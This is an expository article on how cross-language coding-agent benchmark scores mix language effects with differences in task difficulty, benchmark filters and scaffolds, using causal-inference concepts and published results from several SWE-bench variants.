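# Separating language effects from task difficulty in cross-language coding-agent scores

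## How coding agents are scored in different languages, and the gaps reported

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code, using the result of each step to choose the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading. The best-known agent benchmark originally covered only Python. Later benchmarks added Java, Go, Rust, C++ and other languages, and agents usually scored lower on those languages. Models may know Python better, but the tasks in other languages also come from different projects, with different bugs and tests, and much of the software around the models was developed on Python. The scores alone therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the language, which matters to anyone choosing an agent for a Java or Rust codebase based on its Python results.

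### From a bug report to a resolved rate

A benchmark score always reflects both a language model and its scaffold, the software that turns the model's text into action. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and stops the run at a limit on steps or money. SWE-agent and OpenHands are open-source scaffolds that work this way. In Agentless, the model instead follows a fixed sequence of steps, first locating the faulty code and then writing a repair.

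Most of these scores come from issue-resolution tasks, which are built from projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software. Users there report problems as "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", proposed code changes that the project's maintainers review and merge. To make a task, a benchmark builder finds a merged pull request that fixes a reported issue and also adds or changes tests, then restores the repository (the project's whole codebase) to its state just before the fix. The agent receives this snapshot and the text of the issue, and must write its own code change without seeing the developers' change, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

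For each task, the grader applies the agent's change and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that the reported problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass before the fix and must still pass after it, so they catch changes that break something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolved rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves. For example, an agent that resolves 25 of 43 Rust tasks has a Rust resolved rate of 58.1%.

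The recipe needs some adjustment for languages that require compilation, the translation of source code into a runnable program. In Python, a test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet fails. In Rust or Java, the same call can stop the test program from building, so the test has no result before the fix. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts such a test as fail-to-pass if it passes after the fix.

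### Four benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is the usual reference point for Python. The original SWE-bench held 2,294 issues from Python projects, and Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and appropriate tests.

SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same format to C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Its developer, Kabir, working with the SWE-bench team, deliberately kept it small, with 300 tasks from some forty popular repositories and 42 to 44 tasks for each language or pair of related languages. Kabir discarded about 30% of the candidate repositories because they would not build locally or took too long to build or test. Most of the tasks require small changes, and the median gold patch modifies ten lines.

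ByteDance Seed's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) is larger, with 1,632 tasks from 39 repositories in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team started with 2,456 candidates that had passed automatic checks, and 68 annotators with experience in the relevant language then removed tasks with vague descriptions or weak tests. The annotators also estimated how long a human developer would need for each fix. The Python scores come from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

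The newest of the four, SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, automates most of this manual work. Li and colleagues wrote an agent that builds a repository and works out how to run its tests, and used it to assemble 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories in C/C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript/TypeScript and Rust. A language model screens the issue descriptions. The tasks come from pull requests from 2025 and 2026. None is in Python, so the benchmark can be used to compare the other languages with each other but not, by itself, with Python.

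### The early gaps

In 2025, Kabir ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent with a cost limit of $2.50, and it resolved 43% of SWE-bench Multilingual. The same model scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified. Kabir took the 20-point difference as a sign that models are more proficient in Python, but added that the tasks in some languages might have been harder, and that a limited analysis could not determine which factors mattered most.

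The gap was wider still in *Multi-SWE-bench*, which covers nine models in three scaffolds. The team had to adapt each scaffold to the new languages, and renamed the results MagentLess, MSWE-agent and MopenHands. A few rows give the pattern:

| Model and scaffold (resolved rate, %) | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript | Go | Rust | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MagentLess | 44.6 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
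| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MSWE-agent | 45.8 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MopenHands | 52.2 | 21.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 15.9 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI o1, MagentLess | 48.2 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MagentLess | 41.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MSWE-agent | 4.2 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 7.8 |

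Outside Python, no combination of model and scaffold scored above 23.4% in any language, and none scored above 5.1% in JavaScript. Java had the second-highest score in most rows, far below Python.

In the last two rows, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 41.0% of the Python tasks in one scaffold and 4.2% in the other, although its knowledge of Python was the same both times. In the second scaffold, its Java, Go, Rust and C++ rates were all higher than its Python rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores differed less between the two studies. It resolved 63% of SWE-bench Verified according to Kabir, and 45.8% with ByteDance's adapted SWE-agent. This 17-point difference on the same Python benchmark is nearly as large as the 20-point gap between Python and the other languages in Kabir's comparison.

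*Multi-SWE-bench* offers three explanations for the drop outside Python. The first is that its tasks are harder. Annotators estimated that 77.1% of them would take a developer more than 15 minutes, compared with 61.2% in SWE-bench Verified. The second is that all three scaffolds were tuned for Python, and adapting them did not remove the bias. The third is the complexity of the languages themselves: dynamic typing and asynchronous execution in JavaScript and TypeScript, and manual memory management, complicated build systems and intricate type systems in C, C++, Rust and Go.

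Only this last explanation concerns a language effect, meaning a change in success that the language causes while the problem stays the same. It also has the least evidence. The difficulty figures come from annotation and the scaffolds' history is documented, but the complexity argument is an after-the-fact interpretation of the scores, and parts of it fit poorly. Python is dynamically typed too, so dynamic typing can hardly explain why JavaScript trails it. Go manages memory automatically, so manual memory management can hardly explain its scores. The paper also suggests that models have seen more Python and Java than C and C++ in training, which is plausible, but it reports no measurements of the training data.

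### Rankings that contradict each other

Different benchmarks rank the languages in very different orders. If raw scores mainly reflected how well models handle each language, the orders should be roughly the same. The table below uses only results from SWE-agent or its ByteDance adaptation, to keep the scaffold as constant as the published results allow.

| Language (resolved rate, %) | SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Multi-SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, GPT-5.5 |
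|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 58.1 | 6.7 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| Java | 53.5 | 23.4 | 16.1 | 50.0 |
| PHP | 48.8 | – | – | – |
| Ruby | 43.2 | – | – | – |
| JavaScript / TypeScript | 34.9 | 4.8 / 11.2 | 20.4 | 47.5 |
| Go | 31.0 | 5.4 | 39.7 | 34.7 |
| C / C++ | 28.6 | 8.6 / 11.6 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| C# | – | – | 20.5 | 44.9 |

The first two columns are the most informative to compare because they use the same model and closely related scaffolds. In Kabir's results, Rust has the highest rate of all and C/C++ the lowest. On Multi-SWE-bench, the same model's Rust rate is 6.7%, down from 58.1%, which places Rust fifth of seven languages, while C++ ranks second. The language itself did not change between the two studies. The run limits differed somewhat, and ByteDance's agents often ran out of their 50 rounds of interaction, but most of the ninefold difference in Rust probably comes from the tasks.

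Results on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang put the languages in a third order. Li and colleagues write that Java appears to be the easiest language and Rust the hardest, and suggest that success may depend on how much training data exists for each language. Their ranking fits the scores of the best combination of model and scaffold in each language, which are 50.0% for Java (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent) and 37.5% for Rust (Google's Gemini 3 Flash in SWE-agent). It does not fit the scores of most individual models. In SWE-agent, for example, Gemini 3 Flash does best on Rust out of the six languages, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet does worst on Java.

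Average scores also give a different picture from maximum scores. Li and colleagues tested seventeen combinations of model and scaffold on the six language groups. With each combination weighted equally, C/C++ has the highest average at 32.3%, followed by Java at 31.1%, Go at 30.4%, Rust at 29.2%, C# at 26.1% and JavaScript/TypeScript at 24.2%. The top four groups are within about three points of one another, and Rust is five points above the lowest group.

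Every C/C++ rate for the four older models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1) corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 48, while the rates for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fit 66 tasks and not 48. The newer models were probably tested on a different selection of tasks. This would explain why, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in SWE-agent, the JavaScript/TypeScript rate rose from 16.1% to 47.5% while the C/C++ rate fell from 41.7% to 34.8%. A stronger model should not get noticeably worse at C++ on the same tasks. So even within one benchmark, part of the disagreement about which language is hardest may come from differences in the tasks each model was given.

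### The gap in late 2026

The headline gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual has since shrunk, from 20 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.2 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (2026), which draws mostly on the vendors' own figures, lists Opus 4.8 at 88.6% on Verified and 84.4% on Multilingual.

Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on Verified, according to R&D World (2026), which cites Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany each model). It scores 86.6% on Multilingual, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1. The 8.4-point gap is twice that of Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 scores higher on both benchmarks.

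How much the gap has narrowed also depends on how it is measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left 37% of Verified and 57% of Multilingual unresolved, while Fable 5 left 5.0% and 13.4%. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the ratio between the two failure rates rose from about 1.5 to 2.7. For Opus 4.8 the ratio was 1.4. Fable 5's failures amount to roughly 25 Python tasks and 40 tasks in all the other languages together, so a handful of defective or unusually hard tasks can change its ratio a lot. When scores are near the top of the scale, neither measure is a good guide to a model's ability in a language.

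Run conditions have also changed over the period. Kabir used a small fixed budget, while Anthropic runs its current models at maximum reasoning effort and averages five trials. Anthropic also publishes a single Multilingual score for all nine languages, so a weakness in one language could go unnoticed.

New models may soon lack scores for comparing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Multilingual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, included both among its software engineering tests. The September card for Fable 5.1 includes Multilingual and two other SWE-bench variants, but not Verified. Anthropic reports Multilingual scores of 89.1% for Fable 5.1 and 89.5% for Opus 5, so the frontier on that test is just under 90%.

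The gap would look as wide as ever with a different choice of benchmark. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at about 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a figure from the testing firm Vals.ai. Li and colleagues tested the same model in SWE-agent at medium reasoning effort, and it averaged 40.0% over the six language groups of SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a "Python gap" of more than 40 points, ten times the gap for Opus 4.8, although the two models were competing in the same month.

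## What a language effect is, and what can imitate one

A language effect is the difference between two probabilities of success, for the same agent on the same problem, with only the language changed. For a problem *i*, let *p<sub>i</sub>*(Python) be the probability that the agent resolves it when the code is in Python, and *p<sub>i</sub>*(Rust) the probability when the code is in Rust. (These are probabilities because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.) The language effect on that problem is

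*p<sub>i</sub>*(Rust) − *p<sub>i</sub>*(Python),

and the average language effect is the mean of this difference over some stated set of problems.

An ordinary benchmark gives information about only one of the two probabilities for each task. A bug in Django, a web framework written in Python, has no Rust equivalent, so nobody can observe how the agent would have done on it in Rust. Medicine has the same problem, since a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the statistician Holland's name for it, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Unlike a patient, an agent can start again with no memory of the first attempt, so researchers can test it on both versions of a problem whenever both exist. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) did this with 100 programming-contest problems in four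 languages. For a real repository, someone would first have to write the second version.

"Only the language changed" can also mean more than one thing. A Rust version of Django could follow the original line by line, or it could use the structure and libraries that Rust programmers prefer, and an agent might do well on one and badly on the other. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) discusses the general problem that an exposure has no single effect if different ways of changing it lead to different outcomes. The choice of version hardly matters for a short contest problem, but for a large codebase, the language effect has no definite size until someone defines what counts as the same project in another language.

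### A gap with no language effect

A hypothetical agent is equally good at Python and Rust, resolving 80% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones in each language. The benchmark has 100 tasks per language, but the Rust tasks are harder overall.

| Difficulty | Success rate in either language | Python tasks | Python resolved | Rust tasks | Rust resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
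| Medium | 50% | 30 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Hard | 20% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | – | 100 | 65 | 100 | 44 |

The agent scores 65% in Python and 44% in Rust, a gap of 21 points with no language effect. If the agent were instead five points better in Rust than in Python at every difficulty level, resolving 85%, 55% and 25% of tasks, its Rust total would rise to 49%, still 16 points below Python. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that disappears or reverses within subgroups.

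The raw gap in the second version splits into two parts:

raw gap = (Rust tasks in Rust − the same tasks in Python) + (Rust tasks in Python − Python tasks in Python)

−16 = (49 − 44) + (44 − 65) = 5 − 21

The first bracket is the language effect on the Rust tasks, and the second is the difference between the two sets of tasks. Both depend on 44, the score the agent would have gotten on the Rust tasks if they had been in Python. An ordinary benchmark cannot provide that score, so every method for isolating the language effect is a way of estimating it or of building tasks that reveal it.

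Reversals of this kind occur in real agent scores. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), agents repairing publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities had a success rate 14.7 percentage points higher on those from outside GitHub than on those from GitHub. Many of the non-GitHub projects were simple teaching examples with SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker enter database commands through an input field and have well-known fixes. On SQL injection flaws alone, agents did better on the GitHub projects, with a success rate of 46.1% compared with 32.4% on the others. The benchmark has only about ten such flaws, so the reversed gap is uncertain.

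The same work applies the idea to languages. For each language it computes the success rate one would expect from the types of vulnerability in that language's tasks, using each type's average across the whole benchmark:

| Language | Observed success (%) | Expected from vulnerability types (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 31.4 | 28.9 |
| PHP | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Python | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| C | 23.4 | 23.7 |

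The close agreement suggests that the eight-point spread comes mostly from the task mix. The check is weaker for C, because memory-safety flaws dominate the C tasks and are rare in the other three languages, so the benchmark average for those flaws is largely C's own score. C's expected rate would therefore match its observed rate even if the language itself caused the failures. Repair rates can also differ widely between languages within a single vulnerability type. Agents repaired 67.6% of operating-system command injections in JavaScript and 5.9% in Python, although that comparison rests on six vulnerabilities.

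### Three meanings of "weaker in Rust"

An agent may do worse on Rust tasks because the model knows Rust less well, because Rust makes the same job harder for anyone, or because Rust projects tend to involve harder jobs. Only the first two are part of the language effect.

Success is an imperfect measure of competence, which is what most people have in mind when they read a low score. Agents can succeed in a language they know poorly by working around it. Wu and colleagues saw agents prototype in Python before writing the solution in the required language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents taking a more extreme approach in deliberately odd languages such as Befunge-98, writing programs that generate the required program.

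One measure of the difficulty that a language adds for anyone doesn't involve a model. Szabó, Winterer and Su (2024), in *Compilation Quotient (CQ)*, generated more than 12 million random programs that obey the grammar of their language and counted how many the compiler accepted. The share was 48% for C, 0.6% for C++, 0.27% for Java, 0.03% for Go and 0.0004% for Rust. Rust's compiler therefore enforces far more rules beyond grammar than C's does. This doesn't show that bugs are harder to fix in Rust, because programmers don't write random programs, and a program that C's compiler accepts may still crash when it runs. In Kabir's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on Rust and worst on C and C++, the opposite of what you would expect from compiler strictness alone.

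The type of project is the hardest of the three to separate from the language, because people choose languages to suit the work. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small models could rediscover 95 known vulnerabilities. The median model found 81% of those in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, and the paper concludes that difficulty follows language more closely than type of vulnerability. But all the C cases come from heavily reviewed infrastructure (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), while the JavaScript and PHP cases come from web applications. The benchmark has no web application in C and no encryption library in JavaScript, so the data can't show whether the C cases are harder because of the language or because they are infrastructure software.

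### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a feature that differs between the language subsets and affects success, but that the language doesn't cause. A mediator is a feature that the language changes and that in turn affects success. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the feature would change if the same project were rewritten in the other language. Issue clarity is a confounder because a vague bug report would stay vague. Compiler feedback is a mediator because the compiler would report different errors.

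In studies of human programmers, the obvious confounder is skill. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) explains that skilled people write better code and may also prefer certain languages, which makes those languages look good. Agent benchmarks avoid this problem because the same agent works in every language, but the tasks differ between languages.

A third problem is selection, which arises when a benchmark's rules for admitting tasks keep different kinds of tasks in different languages. Selection can affect both confounders and mediators, so it has its own column in the table.

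| Candidate cause | Role | Reason | Filter that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch length | Mixed | Bigger problems need longer patches, but so do wordier languages | Builders favour small, well-defined fixes |
| Repository size | Mostly confounder | It depends mainly on what the project does and how old it is | Projects that are slow to build or test drop out |
| Issue clarity | Confounder | It depends on who reports bugs and how | Reviewers reject vague issues |
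| Build complexity | Disputed | It depends on both the language and the project | Projects that fail to build drop out |
| Test quality | Mostly confounder | It depends on the maintainers' habits, and affects whether the score is right | Reviewers reject weak tests |
| Scaffold tooling | Mediator | A change of language can disable tools made for Python | None |
| Compiler feedback | Mediator | The language determines which errors appear before the program runs | None |

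Scaffold tooling is a mediator only when "the agent" means the model and its scaffold together. To measure the model alone, one has to treat the scaffold's Python-specific tools as a nuisance variable. In *LoLBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks in the scaffold Claude Code and 8.0% in OpenCode, so a language effect measured in one scaffold may not hold in another.

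Controlling for patch length can bias a comparison between languages. Suppose a Java fix and a Python fix both take 30 lines. Java usually needs more lines for the same work, so the Python fix probably does more. Comparing tasks with equal patch lengths therefore compares harder Python problems with easier Java ones, which biases the results in Java's favor. Patch length is a collider, a variable affected by two others, here the language and the size of the problem. Holding a collider fixed creates a link between its causes.

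Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2023), in *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data*, found the same structure in Code Jam, Google's programming contest, where a program's size depends on both its language and its author's skill. They first ran a correlational analysis, which associated Python with better results than average and Java with worse. Then they drew a graph of what plausibly causes what and used it to build a model that compares languages with the participant held fixed and leaves out program size. In this model, Python was associated with worse results than average, C++ with better, and Java with no consistent difference. The first analysis predicted contest ranks more accurately, so predictive accuracy does not show which variables belong in a causal comparison. In both analyses, the differences between languages were small compared with the differences between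 people.

Patch length is also a weak measure of difficulty. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the number of edits alone predicts difficulty poorly, and that the amount of code the agent must understand matters more.

### Is build complexity part of the language?

There is a good case for calling build difficulty a confounder, because it varies widely within a language. One C++ library may be a few files with no dependencies, while another needs a particular compiler version and a dozen system packages. Python projects can also be hard to build, for example when they include parts written in C. Most of this variation reflects a project's age, purpose and maintenance. Benchmark builders also usually set up the environment before the agent starts, so any remaining build problems are partly a result of their setup.

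Other difficulties come from the language itself. A Python project can often run straight after an edit, whereas a C++ project has to compile first, and a large one may take many minutes. An agent with a time limit then gets fewer attempts at the same problem. These difficulties are mediators under the rewriting test, because anyone who rewrote a Python project in C++ would still take on a compiler, a build system and usually slower test runs.

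It makes sense to count build requirements that any equivalent project in the language would share, such as a compilation step, as part of the language effect. Unusual dependencies and neglected build scripts are specific to the project. Published data rarely allow a clean split, so a study should at least state how it counts build complexity. Wu and colleagues, for instance, gave their agents working build configurations for Rust and OCaml, so their comparison excludes the effort of setting up a build but includes compile errors that the agents cause.

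### What adjusting for a mediator removes

Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 problems in Python and in Rust. In Python, 90 of its solutions run without syntax or import errors and 60 pass the tests. In Rust, 70 compile and 50 pass. The total effect of using Rust instead of Python is −10 percentage points. An analyst trying to be fair might compare only the solutions that run, of which 60 of 90 pass in Python (67%) and 50 of 70 in Rust (71%). Rust then appears better by almost five points, because the comparison excludes compile failures, the main reason this agent scored lower in Rust. The 70 solutions that compiled may also come from the easier problems, which would bias the comparison further toward Rust.

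*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can shrink, enlarge or reverse an estimated effect. In its simulation of the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as a mediator, the total effect is a 2-point rise in risk. Adjusting for smoking increases the estimate to 13 points, because it removes the protection that educated women get from smoking less. Compiler feedback could work the same way. If Rust's error messages help an agent catch its mistakes, an analysis that holds feedback constant removes that help and makes Rust look worse than it is in use.

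Holding a mediator fixed is still reasonable when the question calls for it. The result is then a direct effect, and there are two versions. A controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same chosen level in both languages. If *Y*(*L*, *m*) is the agent's success in language *L* with the mediator at level *m*, then, in the notation of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023),

CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(Rust, *m*) − *Y*(Python, *m*)],

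where E is the average over problems. Giving every agent a project that already builds is one way to fix *m*. A natural direct effect instead keeps the mediator, for each problem, at the level it would have had in Python. It asks how the agent would do in Rust if, say, its test runs were as quick as in the Python version.

The right effect to use depends on the decision. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) describes a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease. A health service that wants to know how much good the drug does needs the total effect, including that of the aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin.

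A company choosing an agent for Rust work needs the total effect, because its agent will face the slow builds and compile errors whatever their cause. It also needs test tasks that resemble its own. A model trainer deciding whether to add more Rust to the training data needs the competence part, since more Rust code won't help much if most failures come from builds that run out of time.

Rated difficulty is more useful to the trainer than to the buyer. Annotators who know the language concerned estimated the task times in *Multi-SWE-bench*, so if Rust slows everyone down, the estimates already include the delay. Comparing Rust and Python tasks with equal estimated times therefore removes the difficulty that Rust adds for everyone, and the remaining difference in scores is closer to a measure of the model's own weakness.

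### How admission filters create or hide a gap

Filters can hide a gap between languages by removing the tasks that would have shown it. If many C++ projects are hard to build and the benchmark drops every project that won't build, the remaining C++ projects are easier to build than most. The agent's C++ score is then weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded projects, which may be the kind a buyer has.

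Filters can also create a gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) fills a quota of 40 tasks for each language from a pool of known vulnerabilities, starting with the hardest. If one language had 400 eligible vulnerabilities and another had 50, the quota would take the hardest tenth of the first pool and the hardest four-fifths of the second. The language with more candidates would get harder tasks even if the two pools were equally hard on average.

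A filter that trades one feature off against another can create a subtler distortion. *CVE-Factory* ranks candidate vulnerabilities partly by how easy they should be to reproduce. A Python or Node.js project gets 20 points and a C or C++ project gets between 2 and 5, while a published exploit adds 30 in any language. A C vulnerability is therefore more likely to need a published exploit to be admitted. Published exploits may then be more common among the admitted C tasks than among the admitted Python tasks, even if language and exploits were unrelated in the original pool. This pattern is known as Berkson's paradox. If exploits come with fuller descriptions of the flaw, the C tasks gain an advantage unrelated to the language itself.

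Human review can also remove a larger share of tasks in one language than in another. The manual check in *Multi-SWE-bench* kept 128 of 156 Java candidates (82%) but only 224 of 390 in TypeScript (57%). This difference could widen or narrow the gap between the two languages' scores. Removing tasks with vague issues should raise a language's score because those tasks are harder, while removing tasks with weak tests should lower it because weak tests let wrong fixes pass.

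## Patch size, repository size and issue clarity

Patch size differs between the language subsets and, in at least some benchmarks, predicts whether agents succeed, so it could account for part of the score gap between languages. Repository size and issue clarity also vary by language, but the evidence on how they affect success is harder to interpret.

### How the tasks differ

The tables in *Multi-SWE-bench* let readers compare its seven languages with the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The figures below are averages over tasks, except in the last column, which gives the share of candidate issues that annotators gave the top clarity score on a scale from 0 to 3. A hunk is one continuous block of changes in a patch, and a token is a word or part of a word.

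| Language | Patch lines | Hunks | Files changed | Repository lines | Repository files | Issue tokens | Clearest issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 14 | 2.5 | 1.2 | – | – | 505 | – |
| Java | 90 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 144,000 | 1,000 | 875 | 67 |
| TypeScript | 262 | 16.5 | 9.7 | 570,000 | 21,600 | 551 | 52 |
| JavaScript | 67 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 85,000 | 2,200 | 549 | 97 |
| Go | 101 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 167,000 | 750 | 340 | 50 |
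| Rust | 272 | 16.4 | 4.9 | 79,000 | 380 | 771 | 42 |
| C | 150 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 84,000 | 260 | 477 | 40 |
| C++ | 348 | 19.8 | 5.6 | 106,000 | 320 | 597 | 37 |

The average gold patch is almost five times as long in JavaScript as in Python, and 24 times as long in C++. A few very large patches account for much of this. The 14 tasks from ripgrep, a search tool written in Rust, average 1,605 lines and make up a third of all the patch lines in the Rust subset. Large patches affect medians less. *SWE-Sharp-Bench* (Mhatre, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixes touch an average of 1.2 files in Python, 3.0 in Java and 4.9 in its own C# tasks, but the medians are 1, 2 and 2. The difference in patch size also depends on the benchmark. In SWE-bench Multilingual the median patch is only ten lines, so patch length probably explains less of the score gap there.

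Repository size doesn't clearly favor Python. According to Mhatre and colleagues, the largest Python repository in SWE-bench Verified has 383,000 lines, more than any Go, JavaScript, Rust, C or C++ project in *Multi-SWE-bench*. The very high TypeScript figures come almost entirely from one project, Material UI, which supplies 174 of the 224 tasks.

The share of issues with the top clarity score ranges from 97% in JavaScript to 37% in C++. *Multi-SWE-bench* kept only issues that scored 2 or 3, which removed 16% of the rated TypeScript candidates but no more than 7% in any other language. Part of the range may reflect differences between raters, since annotators worked on languages they had experience in. A team of 14 engineers checked that the annotations for each language were at least 80% accurate, but one group could still have rated more generously than another.

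### Which features go with success

In *Multi-SWE-bench*, agents did worse on tasks with longer gold patches. In most cases, the resolved rate for patches over 600 tokens was about half that for patches under 200 tokens, and in Java it fell to zero for the longest patches. Rates also fell as the number of files in the gold patch rose. The size of that drop depends on the scaffold. MagentLess, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, beat the two more flexible scaffolds on single-file fixes in five of the seven languages, although it did worse overall.

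Halving the success rate would not account for most of the gap with Python. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Python rate in the adapted SWE-agent is about 23%, close to its Java rate, but its rates in the other six languages were all below 12%. This check is rough because success fell further for the longest patches and many patches outside Python are short.

Issue length had no consistent effect. Longer descriptions went with lower resolved rates in Python and higher ones in Go. *Multi-SWE-bench* suggests that some long issues give the location of the bug and the steps to fix it, while others are long because the problem is complicated. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its introduction that models generally do better with longer descriptions. Applying the same correction for issue length to every language would therefore be wrong for some of them.

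Patch size partly reflects the type of task. In *RealSWE* (2026), which includes Python and three other languages, the gold patch averages 187 lines for feature requests and 82 for bug fixes, and every model did worse on feature requests. A language subset with more feature requests would therefore look harder. *Multi-SWE-bench* also reports that agents do best on bug fixes, but its figures can't establish this because they are shares of all tasks, not success rates within each type. For each language, the percentages for bug fixes, new features and improvements to features add up to the overall resolved rate.

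Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, combined the size measures into one score:

complexity = files changed + hunks + lines changed / 10

The average gold patch scores 7.1 in Python, 19.2 in Java and 47.6 in C++. DeepSeek-V3.1's bug-fixing rates follow the same order, at 56.4%, 31.2% and 19.6%. With only three languages, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so the comparison within each language is more informative:

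| Average gold-patch complexity, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tasks | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Unresolved tasks | 9.5 | 26.5 | 54.3 |

The tasks the agent resolved were small in all three languages, but Java and C++ had more large tasks for it to fail on. You would expect this if the task mix caused much of the gap, although it doesn't rule out a language effect as well.

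Some of the effect of size comes from spending limits. Sonwane and colleagues allowed $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 68.9% of the Python tasks, more than DeepSeek-V3.1, but only 15.6% of the Java tasks and 8.0% of the C++ tasks, often because it reached the spending limit before producing a patch. A larger budget would probably have reduced the penalty for large tasks, and therefore the gap between languages.

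### Repository size and language entropy

Resolved rates in *Multi-SWE-bench* generally fall as repositories get larger, but several large Java projects are exceptions. A measure of how many languages a repository mixes, called language entropy, shows a clearer trend. If a repository contains *n* languages and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the proportion of its code in language *i*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*,

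summed over the *n* languages. With natural logarithms, a repository in a single language has an entropy of 0, a 90/10 split between two languages gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Agents usually did better on repositories with lower entropy. Google's Java library gson, for example, has an entropy near zero and a relatively high resolved rate.

*Multi-SWE-bench* concludes that simple and consistent code helps agents, but entropy measures only the proportions of the languages in a repository, and a single-language project can still be badly organized. The trend also pools repositories from all seven languages. Java has the highest resolved rates, and the paper names low entropy as one likely reason why agents do well on its large Java projects. If Java projects tend to have low entropy, some of the trend may just be the difference between Java and the other languages. Comparing high-entropy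 and low-entropy projects within one language would be a better test, but C, Go and TypeScript have only three repositories each in the benchmark.

### Predicting success from static features

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested how well such features predict success on a much larger scale. They used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, all attempted by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in OpenHands. The model made an average of 4.8 attempts per task, with up to 100 steps in each. It solved about half of the tasks on every attempt, about a third on none, and the other 18% on some.

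The study describes each task by static features, which researchers can compute without running an agent. Al-Haque and Johnson started with 63 features of the gold patch, the repository and the issue text, and dropped nine that largely duplicated others, leaving 54. They trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would succeed at least once, and tested them on the other 20%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

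| Features used | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | 13 | 0.846 |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Issue text | 27 | 0.599 |
| Gold patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

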